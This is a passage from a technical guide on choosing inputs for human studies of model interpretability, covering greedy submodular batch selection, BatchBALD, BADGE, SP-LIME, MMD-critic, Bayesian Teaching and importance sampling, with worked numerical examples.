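The guarantee is a little higher for small batches, at 75% for two items and about 65% for ten. In the example with six rules, the greedy batch reaches 83%. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ for all such functions unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

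They also point out that submodularity lets a researcher check how close a batch is to the best possible one. The inequality in step 2 holds for any batch, so adding the $k$ largest remaining gains to the chosen batch's value gives an upper limit on the best possible value. In the example, after the greedy algorithm has picked R and P, Q would add one rule and nothing else would add any, so no batch of two can test more than six rules. This check often guarantees that the chosen batch achieves much more than 63% of the best possible value.

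The other use is to speed up the selection. An item's gain never rises as the batch grows, so its old gain is an upper limit on its current one. The program can therefore skip every item whose old gain is below the best current gain it has found. Golovin and Krause found that this shortcut made an adaptive version of the algorithm roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-placement problems.

### When information has diminishing returns

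Let $y_A$ stand for all the answers to batch $A$. The joint information gain is the entropy of $y_A$ minus the entropy that would remain if the researcher knew the unknown $\theta$. If the answers are independent given $\theta$, adding an input $x$ to the batch raises the joint gain by

$$H(y_x \mid y_A) - H(y_x \mid \theta).$$

The first term is the average uncertainty about the new answer given the answers to the rest of the batch, and a larger batch can only reduce it. The second term is the noise in the new answer, which doesn't depend on the batch. The increase can therefore only shrink as the batch grows, which makes the joint gain submodular. The increase is also never negative, because under this assumption $\theta$ predicts the new answer at least as well as the other answers do. The greedy algorithm therefore collects at least 63% of the information that the best batch of the same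 size could give. This information is measured in bits under the researcher's response model, so the guarantee can be meaningless if the model is bad.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves this result and shows that the independence condition matters. In its counterexample, the unknown is whether two fair coins show different faces. Seeing either coin alone gives no information about this, but seeing both gives a full bit, so the second observation is worth more than the first.

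Price guesses can behave like the coins. Suppose participants' general price levels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of \$100,000, and someone who counts bathrooms guesses \$40,000 more for an apartment with extra bathrooms. A single guess for that apartment gives only about 0.03 bits about the belief, because a high guess may come from someone with a high price level. A second guess, for an otherwise identical apartment without the extra bathrooms, shows how much the bathrooms changed the participant's price. If the participant is consistent, the two guesses together give the whole bit.

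The participant's price level affects both guesses in this example, so the guesses are not independent given the belief alone. They are independent given both the belief and the price level, so the joint gain about these two unknowns is submodular. However, a researcher who maximised that gain would use judgements to learn price levels. It is more direct to treat the two apartments as one item that requires two judgements.

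Learning during the session causes a different problem, because the answer to an input depends on which inputs came before it. Suppose everyone needs one question to get used to a new kind of explanation and answers that question at random. On the next question, people who can use the explanation are right with probability 0.9, and everyone else is right with probability 0.5. If half the participants belong to each group, any input shown alone gives zero bits about who can use the explanation, but the same input shown second gives about 0.15 bits. A greedy algorithm that scores inputs one at a time therefore gives every input a score of zero. Golovin and Krause note that their theory doesn't directly cover problems in which choosing an item changes the underlying state. A practice round, such as the ten practice apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, helps because much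 of the learning then happens before the test.

Diminishing returns can also fail when the researcher values a batch by the decision it leads to, because it may take several observations to change a decision. Krause and Guestrin show this in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014). If one explanation method leads another by three right answers, four more judgements could reverse the order but one could not, so each input on its own has a decision value of zero.

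### Inputs that differ in cost

When some inputs take more money or time than others, the batch has to fit a budget instead of a fixed number of inputs. The natural greedy rule is to pick the input with the largest gain per unit of money or time, which Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recommend for single questions.

On its own, this rule can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 60 seconds and the pool has two inputs: a picture that takes 1 second and gives 0.02 bits, and a passage that takes 60 seconds and gives 0.9 bits. The picture gives more bits per second, so the rule picks it first, which leaves too little time for the passage. The researcher gets 0.02 bits instead of 0.9.

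Krause and Guestrin describe a method that restores the 63% guarantee. It tries every set of three inputs that fits the budget as a starting point, completes each one with the ratio rule and keeps the best result. The work grows with the fifth power of the pool size, compared with the square for equal costs, so the method is impractical for a pool of 1,000. They also mention a much faster algorithm that guarantees half as much, about 32%. One way to get that guarantee is to take the better of the batch built by the ratio rule and the best single input. In the example, this comparison picks the passage.

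### Answers that arrive between choices

A researcher who fixes a batch in advance can't use earlier answers to choose later questions, and sometimes has to ask many more questions as a result. Suppose a participant thinks the model prices an apartment above a million dollars whenever its floor area exceeds some threshold. The pool holds 1,000 apartments of different sizes, and the participant never makes a mistake. The researcher can place the threshold between two apartments next to each other in size with 10 questions, by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. With a fixed batch, the researcher would have to ask about all 1,000 apartments to be sure of doing the same.

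A researcher who works in rounds keeps much of the advantage. Two rounds need at most 62 questions, with 31 evenly spaced apartments in the first batch and up to 31 from the remaining gap in the second. A crowdsourced study could run a first wave of questions, fit the response model and then choose a second batch.

Golovin and Krause extended submodularity to choices that depend on earlier answers. Let $\psi$ be the inputs shown so far together with their answers, and let $\Delta(x \mid \psi)$ be the expected increase in value from showing $x$ next. The value is *adaptively submodular* if

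$$\Delta(x \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(x \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and possibly more. If the expected increases are also never negative, picking the input with the largest expected increase at each step achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the average value of the best plan with the same number of questions. The comparison includes plans that look ahead, so in these problems greedy choice can't lose more than 37% by being short-sighted.

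The guarantee weakens gradually as the researcher's calculations become less accurate. If the program always picks an input whose expected increase is at least half the largest available, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%.

The condition holds when people answer without errors, each answer rules out some hypotheses, and the value is the total prior probability of the hypotheses ruled out. It doesn't hold for information gain with noisy answers, because an input can become more valuable after more answers. In the apartment session, a "no" after a "yes" raised the expected gain from another small apartment from 0.211 bits back to 0.531. The joint information from the same questions is still submodular for a fixed batch, because it averages over all the possible answers, whereas the adaptive condition has to hold after every possible sequence of them.

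*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that this failure can greatly increase the number of tests needed. When the researcher wants to know only which class a hypothesis belongs to, greedily choosing tests by their information gain about the classes can take on the order of $n / \log n$ times as many tests as the best plan, where $n$ is the number of hypotheses. This happens because some tests are far more useful together than separately, and a greedy rule that looks at one test at a time misses them.

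Their alternative replaces each theory of how a person answers with many copies, one for each pattern of mistakes the person might make. Each copy determines the answer to every question. The researcher only needs to know which theory is right, so the algorithm links every pair of copies that belong to different theories and weights each link by the product of the two copies' probabilities. An answer cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two copies, and the algorithm picks the question that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost. The total weight cut is adaptively submodular, and the algorithm's expected cost is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times that of the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely copy. With $p_{\min} = 1/1000$, the factor is about 15, which limits how badly the algorithm can do but is too loose to show that it is efficient.

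Golovin and colleagues tested a faster approximation by using it to choose between economic theories of how people make risky decisions. It usually did better than information gain and several other rules in their experiments, and in a study with human participants it could classify people by theory in real time. An interpretability study of which of several rules a participant attributes to a model has the same structure, although their participants judged financial choices rather than models.

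### BatchBALD

*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) applied the greedy algorithm to joint information to choose images for training classifiers. It picks one image, then repeatedly picks the image that adds the most information to those already chosen, until the batch is full. Earlier work had scored each image separately by Bayesian active learning by disagreement, the method of Houlsby and colleagues, and taken the images with the highest scores.

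The program estimates the joint gain from random draws of the unknown $\theta$, as it would for a single input, but it uses the probability of every pattern of answers to the batch instead of the probability of each answer. Two inputs give overlapping information when the probabilities of their answers rise and fall together across draws. All inputs have to use the same draws, because separate draws for each input would hide this overlap.

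The number of patterns doubles with each yes/no judgement. A batch of 10 has 1,024 patterns, which is easy to handle, but a batch of 20 has about a million. Kirsch and colleagues used images with at least ten possible labels each, so they could calculate the entropy exactly for only about the first four images in a batch. For larger batches, they estimated it from a random sample of 10,000 patterns. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, developed an approximation that is faster, especially for large batches.

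For a human study, BatchBALD needs a response model that gives answer probabilities and a plausible distribution over $\theta$. If one person responds to several inputs, $\theta$ must also include whatever makes that person's answers alike, such as skill or strictness. BatchBALD's score then includes information gained about skill, which may not be what the researcher wants.

### Methods that look for diversity

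Other methods don't calculate joint information. They measure how different the inputs are and avoid picking similar ones.

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a *core-set*, a small subset from which a model can learn nearly as much as from the whole pool. In the usual version, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the inputs are. The method repeatedly adds the input farthest from everything already chosen. It needs no model of people's answers, so it can run before the first participant arrives. However, it doesn't account for how useful an answer would be, so it will probably select a blurred photograph that has no near neighbours.

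Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combined diversity with uncertainty in a method called BADGE. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that a training example would make to a network's weights. The program doesn't know the label yet, so it calculates the gradient as if the network's own best guess were right. For an input with features $z$ and predicted label probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the part of the gradient that belongs to label $i$ is

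$$\big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = \hat y]\big)\, z,$$

where $\hat y$ is the most likely label and $\mathbf{1}[i = \hat y]$ is 1 for that label and 0 otherwise. Only the weights in the last layer enter the calculation.

For a yes/no question, the gradient is about $0.14$ times as long as $z$ if the network gives its guess a probability of 0.9, and about $0.71$ times as long if it gives a probability of 0.5. The gradient for the uncertain input is five times as long as the one for the confident input, relative to $z$. Ash and colleagues prove that any other label would produce a gradient at least as long, so using the guess gives a cautious estimate of the input's effect.

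BADGE then draws inputs at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an input's vector and the nearest vector already in the batch. Vectors that are long or point in new directions tend to be far from the others. The batch therefore ends up with varied inputs that the model is uncertain about, and the researcher has no setting to tune.

With human judgements, though, BADGE shares a weakness with selection by uncertainty, which is that it favours pictures on which people are already known to split evenly. Spreading the vectors apart stops it from choosing twenty copies of one such picture, but it can still choose twenty different ones. BatchBALD would give all of them a score near zero because it subtracts the noise.

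A *determinantal point process* is a way of drawing random batches that rarely contain similar items. Each input again has a vector, and the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the table of products between its vectors. For two vectors of lengths $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\alpha$, the determinant is

$$a^2 b^2 \sin^2 \alpha.$$

The vectors of identical inputs have an angle of zero between them, so identical inputs never appear together. For given lengths, vectors at right angles have the highest probability. The researcher can lengthen an input's vector when an answer to that input would be more useful.

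If the response model is a Gaussian process and numerical answers have noise variance $v$, the formula for joint information also contains a determinant. A batch gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det(I + K/v)$ bits, where $K$ holds the prior covariances between the inputs' scores and $I$ is the identity matrix. With prior variance equal to $v$, two unrelated inputs give 1 bit and two perfectly correlated ones give about 0.79. Because similar inputs give less joint information under this model, the researcher doesn't need a separate diversity term.

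*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) proposed choosing batches this way and found that a greedy approximation that takes little compute gave competitive results. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same approach for questions that ask a person to compare two options, and reports that it performed best among the batch methods tested. Ash and colleagues compared this approach with the distance-based sampling in BADGE and found almost identical accuracy, but BADGE was much faster.

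The four methods have different requirements, and a researcher who starts without any human answers may have to use the one that requires the least.

| Method | What it needs from the response model | How it avoids repetition |
|---|---|---|
| BatchBALD | Answer probabilities under many possible values of the unknown | Counts shared information once |
| Core-set | Nothing, only meaningful distances between inputs | Picks inputs far from those already chosen |
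| BADGE | A fitted network with answer probabilities and features for each input | Favours gradients far from those already chosen |
| Determinantal point process | Similarities between inputs, and a usefulness score if the researcher wants one | Makes batches of similar inputs improbable |

### Comparisons with random selection

Most of the direct comparisons come from training classifiers on data that already had labels. Kirsch and colleagues expanded a set of handwritten digits to include three slightly different versions of each image, then chose ten images at a time. Choosing the images with the highest individual scores did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD was unaffected by the copies. On a harder set of letters and digits, with batches of five, choosing by individual scores again did no better than random selection, but BatchBALD did.

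On the original digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, while the single-score method needed 120. To reach 95%, they needed 200 and 250. The saving was proportionally smaller on a larger set of photographs, where BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% and the single-score method needed 1,330. Each median comes from six runs.

Ash and colleagues covered more conditions, comparing seven selection methods across 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size. BADGE did best overall. On complex data, the core-set method often did worse than random selection unless the network was well suited to images, because other networks didn't produce meaningful distances between inputs. Selecting for diversity tended to help most in the early rounds, and selecting for uncertainty helped most later. A simple rule that picked the inputs with the smallest gap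 between the probabilities of the top two labels did as well as BADGE with batches of 100 or 1,000, and did worse only with batches of 10,000.

Those batches are far larger than the 20 predictions or 15 images that a participant in an interpretability study might see. Small batches leave less room for repetition, but the copied digits show that a researcher who picks only 20 inputs can still waste most of them if the pool is full of near-duplicates. Each image in those datasets also had one fixed label, whereas people disagree about the same input.

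A more recent comparison from interpretability concerns training data rather than questions for people. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders for three language models on 1% to 10% of the usual 500 million activations. They selected the activations either at random or by the farthest-point rule that core-set methods use. They had a language model write a description of each feature and tested how well the description predicted the feature's activity on new text. The farthest-point rule gave higher scores in 79% of matched comparisons.

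Random selection better preserved the original language model's behaviour when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activity. It picks common activations more often, while the farthest-point rule favours unusual ones, especially large ones. The 79% figure is how often one rule won, not by how much, and no person judged the descriptions. Even so, anyone choosing inputs for participants faces the same trade-off. A varied batch covers more of the possible cases, but its unweighted average no longer describes the pool.

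### Batches for estimating an average

If the estimand is an average over the pool, the researcher can choose the batch to estimate that average well. Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2012), in *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields*, link inputs in a network, with stronger links between more similar inputs. Their response model assumes that linked inputs tend to have similar answers. Given some answers, the model predicts the rest and gives a covariance $\Sigma_{uv}$ for every pair of unanswered inputs $u$ and $v$, which measures how much the errors in the two predictions vary together.

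The average depends on the sum of all the answers, so the batch should make the variance of that sum as small as possible. Asking about input $v$ reduces the variance by

$$\frac{\left(\sum_u \Sigma_{uv}\right)^2}{\Sigma_{vv}},$$

where the sum runs over all unanswered inputs, including $v$ itself. An input is valuable if its answer would also correct the predictions for many others.

Suppose a pool has ten inputs, each with variance 1. Eight are similar, with a covariance of 0.5 between every pair, and the other two are uncorrelated with every other input. The variance of the sum is 38. Asking about one of the eight lowers it by $(1 + 7 \times 0.5)^2 = 20.25$, while asking about an uncorrelated input lowers it by only 1. A rule based on each input's own uncertainty would rank all ten equally. Each further question about the similar group lowers the variance by less (6.75 for the second and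 about 3.4 for the third), but the greedy algorithm still selects five of the eight before an uncorrelated input. A core-set method would pick both uncorrelated inputs within its first three choices.

Ma and colleagues prove that the reduction in variance is submodular in their model, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. The proof assumes that similarity can only push answers in the same direction. They also extend the method to inputs with different costs. If the model is right, the researcher loses nothing by choosing the whole batch in advance, because the variances don't depend on the answers. The basic model treats answers as exact, but the researcher can account for noisy human judgements by adding a point for each answer and linking it only to its input.

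Their experiment tests a related rule, not this method for averages. The rule minimises the total of the separate variances, and the task was to sort 1,711 computer scientists into four research areas using a co-authorship network. Averaged over 120 repetitions, the rule did better than both random selection and a rule based on information gain. For an interpretability study, the hard part would be the network of similarities, since two texts that a language model represents similarly may differ greatly in how hard people find them. If the network is wrong, the predictions for the unanswered inputs can bias the estimated average, an error that plain random selection avoids.

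## Inputs that help people understand a model and inputs that test them

Researchers use the batches described so far to collect answers. Many studies also show people inputs with the model's outputs before the test, to teach them how the model behaves. These inputs form a *teaching set*, which changes what a person believes about the model. Researchers then measure those beliefs with a *test set*. Both sets come from the same pool, but a set that is ideal for one purpose can be poor for the other.

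Suppose the pool holds 1,000 apartments, one for each floor area from 501 to 1,500 square feet. The model outputs "above a million dollars" whenever the area is over 1,000 square feet. Participants know that the model uses a threshold but not where it lies. The best teaching set has two apartments, with areas of 1,000 and 1,001 square feet, shown with the model's outputs. Anyone who sees them can predict the model's output for every apartment in the pool.

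The same two apartments are a poor test for people who haven't seen the outputs. Someone who puts the threshold at 1,050 and someone who puts it at 1,400 would both say "no" to both apartments and score 50%, although the first would be right on about 95% of the pool and the second on about 60%. A test on 20 random apartments would usually show which of them understands the model better. As a teaching set, though, 20 random apartments would leave an average gap of about 95 square feet between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes", and participants would have to guess where in that gap the threshold lies.

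### SP-LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called SP-LIME for choosing a teaching set. It builds on LIME, their technique for explaining a single prediction. To explain how a classifier treats a document, LIME deletes random words from it many times and records the classifier's output for each altered version. It then fits a linear model to the results by minimising

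$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the altered version $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's output, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original document $x$. The linear model may use only a few words, such as six or ten. Each word's weight shows how far its presence raises or lowers the output.

People won't read thousands of these explanations, so SP-LIME picks a few inputs that together show as many of the important features as possible:

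1. Run LIME on every input. Put the sizes of the weights, without their signs, into a matrix $W$ with one row per input and one column per feature.
2. Give each feature $j$ a global importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so that features with large weights in many inputs count most.
3. Define the coverage of a set $V$ of inputs as the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:
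$$c(V) = \sum_j I_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\big].$$
4. Use the greedy algorithm to pick inputs for high coverage, up to the number that the person is willing to read.

Coverage is submodular, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies.

For example, take a classifier that gives the probability that a film review is positive. The table shows the weights of four words in four reviews, in percentage points. The researcher can show two of these reviews.

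| Review | "dull" | "superb" | "plot" | "Friday" | Coverage on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Importance of the word | √16 = 4 | √9 = 3 | √4 = 2 | √1 = 1 | |

The algorithm picks review A first. It then picks D, which adds 3, while C would add 2 and B would add nothing because A already covers "dull". Together, A and D cover all four words, for a total of 10. The two reviews with the highest individual coverage, A and B, would total only 7.

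Review D has the smallest weights in the table, yet the algorithm chooses it over C because any weight above zero counts as full coverage. One appearance of "plot" also counts as enough, even if the word raises the output in some reviews and lowers it in others. The method assumes that people understand how the classifier uses a word once they have seen it in one explanation. It also needs features that recur across inputs, as words do. Patches of a photograph don't recur, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of images to future work.

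### Tests of SP-LIME with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with workers on Mechanical Turk, using two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned to rely on accidental clues, such as words in the posts' headers, and the other was trained on cleaned posts. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages (57.3% versus 69.0%).

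Participants saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment tested two explanation methods (LIME and a simpler one) with two ways of choosing documents (coverage and random selection), using 100 participants for each combination. With both explanation methods, people picked the better classifier more often when the documents were chosen by the coverage rule.

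In another experiment, participants saw ten documents with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the worse classifier should ignore. In the first round, ten people each produced a cleaned classifier. Each of these went to five new people, who each cleaned it further, and a third round did the same with the resulting 50 to produce 250. The classifiers did better on the web pages when SP-LIME chose the documents than when the choice was random. Over the three rounds, people removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random documents. SP-LIME's coverage rule favours documents with new words, so part of its advantage may come from giving people more words to delete.

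Both experiments scored results on web pages that participants never saw, so participants could not score higher by remembering the documents. But the experiments tested whether people could choose or repair a classifier, not whether they could predict its outputs.

In a smaller experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues picked the images by hand. They deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. These two were the useful teaching examples because the animal and the background suggest different labels. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing explanations of the same ten images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison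 group looked at the images twice without explanations, so the extra time may account for some of the change.

### Typical and untypical examples

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed MMD-critic, which needs only a measure of similarity between inputs, whereas SP-LIME needs an explanation of every input. MMD-critic picks *prototypes*, which are typical of the data, and *criticisms*, which the prototypes represent badly. Showing both is meant to stop people from generalising too far from typical cases.

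Let $k(x, z)$ be the similarity of two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. For a pool $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and prototypes $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term is large when the prototypes resemble one another, and the second is large when they resemble many inputs in the pool. The third doesn't depend on the prototypes. The program picks prototypes greedily to make the total small.

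To find criticisms, it calculates for each input $x$ the difference

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x, z_j),$$

which is positive where the prototypes underrepresent the pool and negative where they overrepresent it. The program picks inputs for which this difference is far from zero, and a determinant like the one in a determinantal point process keeps them varied.

Suppose a pool has six ordinary apartments, three large ones and one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Let apartments of the same kind have similarity 1 and apartments of different kinds have similarity 0. MMD-critic first picks an ordinary apartment, which gives a discrepancy of 0.26. Adding a large one reduces it to 0.06, and adding another ordinary one reduces it to about 0.016. With these three prototypes, the difference is 0.10 for the odd apartment, about −0.07 for the ordinary ones and about −0.03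 for the large ones, so the odd apartment becomes the criticism. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the model badly overpriced apartments of this kind. But unless the similarity measure comes from the model, MMD-critic would find such an apartment only because it is unusual, whether or not the model gets its price wrong.

The guarantee for greedy selection holds here only under restrictive conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides about the paper, gives a sufficient condition that limits how similar different inputs can be. To meet it in a pool of 1,000, the similarity between any two inputs would have to be below about one billionth of an input's similarity to itself. Greedy selection may still work well in ordinary pools, as it does with the ten apartments, but without that guarantee.

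Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with four participants, who each answered 18 scored questions after three practice questions. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a randomly drawn image belonged to.

| What represented each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
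| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| A much larger collection of images | 56% | 1.86 |

The test images were drawn at random, so the questions did not favour typical or untypical animals. But the 72 answers gave only 18 per condition, so the 12.5-point gap between the top two rows would have a standard error of about 13 points even if all the answers were independent. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, also pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. In a later comparison in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), MMD-critic scored 53.18 with prototypes alone and 50.64 with criticisms added, the opposite order from the pilot.

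### Bayesian Teaching

Any method for choosing examples assumes something about how people learn from them. *Bayesian Teaching* states the assumption as a probability model of the learner. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define the probability of showing an explanation $x$ to convey a target belief $\Theta$ as

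$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}.$$

Here $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ is the probability that the modelled learner assigns to the target after seeing $x$, and $P(x)$ is a prior that can favour some explanations, such as shorter ones. If the prior treats all explanations alike, the program shows each one with probability proportional to $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$. A researcher can also take the explanation with the highest probability instead of sampling.

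Suppose that, in the three-apartment example from the discussion of expected information gain, the model counts bathrooms and a participant initially gives this a probability of 0.5. The participant also expects the model's outputs to follow the probabilities given there for people's answers. A "yes" for the small apartment with three bathrooms would raise the participant's probability that the model counts bathrooms to 0.9, a "no" for the large apartment with one bathroom would raise it to 0.8, and the output for the medium apartment would leave it at 0.5. The program therefore shows the three apartments with probabilities of about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23.

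The large apartment is nearly as good as the small one for teaching, but as a test question it would give only 0.091 bits, compared with 0.531 for the small one. This is because the researcher already knows the model's output when choosing a teaching example, but doesn't yet know the participant's answer when choosing a test question.

### People expect a classifier to see what they see

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method with 631 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two categories an image classifier had chosen for each. The classifier was right on 50 and wrong on 100. Participants were not told the right answers during the test. They received $2.50 for about 15 minutes.

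Some participants also saw four example images, two from each category. The program chose them by calculating how likely a learner given only those four would be to put the photograph in the same category as the classifier did. The learner was a copy of the classifier whose last stage used the four examples. In the "helpful" condition, this probability was always above 0.8. Some participants also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's choice.

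People who saw no explanations mostly assumed that the classifier would see what they saw, which Yang and colleagues call *belief projection*. These participants predicted 85.3% of the classifier's correct answers but only 32.5% of its mistakes. Someone who always named the true category would predict 100% and 0%, respectively. Familiar categories made the classifier's correct answers easier to predict and its mistakes harder, as expected from belief projection.

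People who saw both helpful examples and saliency maps predicted 44.0% of the classifier's mistakes and 78.9% of its correct answers. Their overall score was 55.0%, compared with 49.8% without explanations. Most of the improvement on mistakes seems to come from the maps. Helpful examples beat "random" ones when the classifier was right, but made no clear difference when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the modelled learner gives both categories equal odds before seeing the examples, whereas people start from their own view of the photograph.

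The "random" condition was also easier to beat than random selection would have been, because Yang and colleagues spread its example sets evenly across the range of calculated helpfulness. About two fifths of the sets had a probability below 0.4 and pointed towards the wrong answer. The comparison shows that misleading examples do harm, but not how much better the method is than drawing examples at random. In a separate preference study with 74 people, some participants chose between helpful examples and randomly drawn ones, and preferred the helpful ones 53% of the time.

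The program chose each set of examples using the classifier's answer to the photograph, so participants could score well by picking the category whose examples looked more like the photograph. The scores are a fair test of whether the examples explain that one answer. To find out whether people had learned how the classifier behaves in general, the researcher would have to ask them about new photographs without showing examples.

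### Drawing the test inputs separately

People tested on the same inputs they studied can score well from memory alone. Suppose a participant sees 20 inputs with the model's yes/no outputs and is then tested on the same 20. If they remember 12 of the outputs and guess the other eight, they will score 80% on average, even if they have learned nothing about how the model works. In that case, they would average 50% on new inputs.

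A test on new inputs can also be too easy if the researcher chooses inputs that suit the explanation. Suppose an explanation gives the model's correct output for 70% of the pool, and people always follow it. They would score about 70% on random inputs but 100% on inputs picked to illustrate the explanation. A test of prototypes has a similar bias, because it leaves out the unusual inputs that people may find hardest.

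The researcher can avoid both problems by first drawing the test inputs at random from the pool, then choosing the teaching set from the rest. The researcher should also keep near-duplicates of test inputs out of the teaching set. To compare two ways of choosing a teaching set, the researcher gives every group the same test and includes a group taught with the same number of randomly chosen inputs. Another group should receive no teaching, because participants in Yang and colleagues' control group predicted most of the classifier's correct answers without any explanation.

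A mix of test inputs that doesn't match the pool can reverse a study's conclusion about an explanation. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the test photographs, so explanations that made people expect mistakes tended to raise their scores. If the classifier had been right on 80% of the photographs, and people had predicted its correct answers and its mistakes at the same rates as before, participants without explanations would have scored about 74.7% and those with helpful examples and maps about 71.9%. The explanations raise the overall score only if the classifier is right on less than about 64% of the test inputs.

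## Choosing inputs to estimate an average score

Randomly drawn inputs work well when what the researcher wants to measure is common, but badly when it is rare. For example, to check the explanation that a neuron in an image classifier responds to lizards, a researcher asks people which photographs in the pool show a lizard. If only 1% do, a random sample of 90 contains no lizard with probability $0.99^{90} \approx 0.40$. In about two in five such studies, the researcher would collect 90 correct "no" answers and learn almost nothing about the explanation.

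Importance sampling is the usual remedy. The researcher shows some inputs more often than others and weights the answers to undo the imbalance.

### Weights for an uneven sample

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of drawing input $x$ under plain random selection, which is $1/N$ in a pool of $N$ inputs. Write $h(x)$ for the quantity to average, such as 1 for a photograph with a lizard and 0 for any other. The estimand is $\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$. The researcher draws $n$ inputs independently with different probabilities $q(x)$ and calculates

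$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

An input that is drawn five times as often as it would be under random selection counts one fifth as much. Over repeated draws, each term averages $\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) = \mu$, so the estimate is unbiased for any $q$ that gives a positive probability to every input where $h(x)$ isn't zero.

A poor choice of $q$ can still make the estimate very noisy, because the variance is

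$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,h(x)^2}{q(x)} - \mu^2\right].$$

The sum in the brackets is the average, over draws from $q$, of the square of $p(x)|h(x)|/q(x)$. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Here the average is $\sum_x p(x)|h(x)|$, which doesn't depend on $q$, so the sum can't go below the square of that number. It reaches this minimum when the ratio $p(x)|h(x)|/q(x)$ is the same for every input that can come up, which means that

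$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,|h(x)|.$$

In the lizard example, the researcher would ideally show only photographs that contain a lizard. Each would then have a weight of 0.01, so every draw would give exactly 0.01 and a single judgement would be enough. But the researcher would have to know in advance which photographs contain lizards, and would need their number to calculate the weight. In practice the researcher has to guess, and the number of judgements saved depends on how good the guess is.

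### Sampling with the help of a machine rater

The guess can come from a machine rater, a model that predicts the answer a person would give. Suppose it flags 2% of the photographs, including 90% of those that show a lizard. Then 45% of the flagged photographs show a lizard, compared with about 0.1% of the others.

The researcher can draw a fixed number of photographs from each group and combine the two rates according to the groups' shares of the pool. If group $g$ makes up a share $W_g$ of the pool, has a lizard rate of $r_g$ and receives $n_g$ judgements, the variance of the combined estimate is

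$$\sum_g \frac{W_g^2\, r_g(1-r_g)}{n_g}.$$

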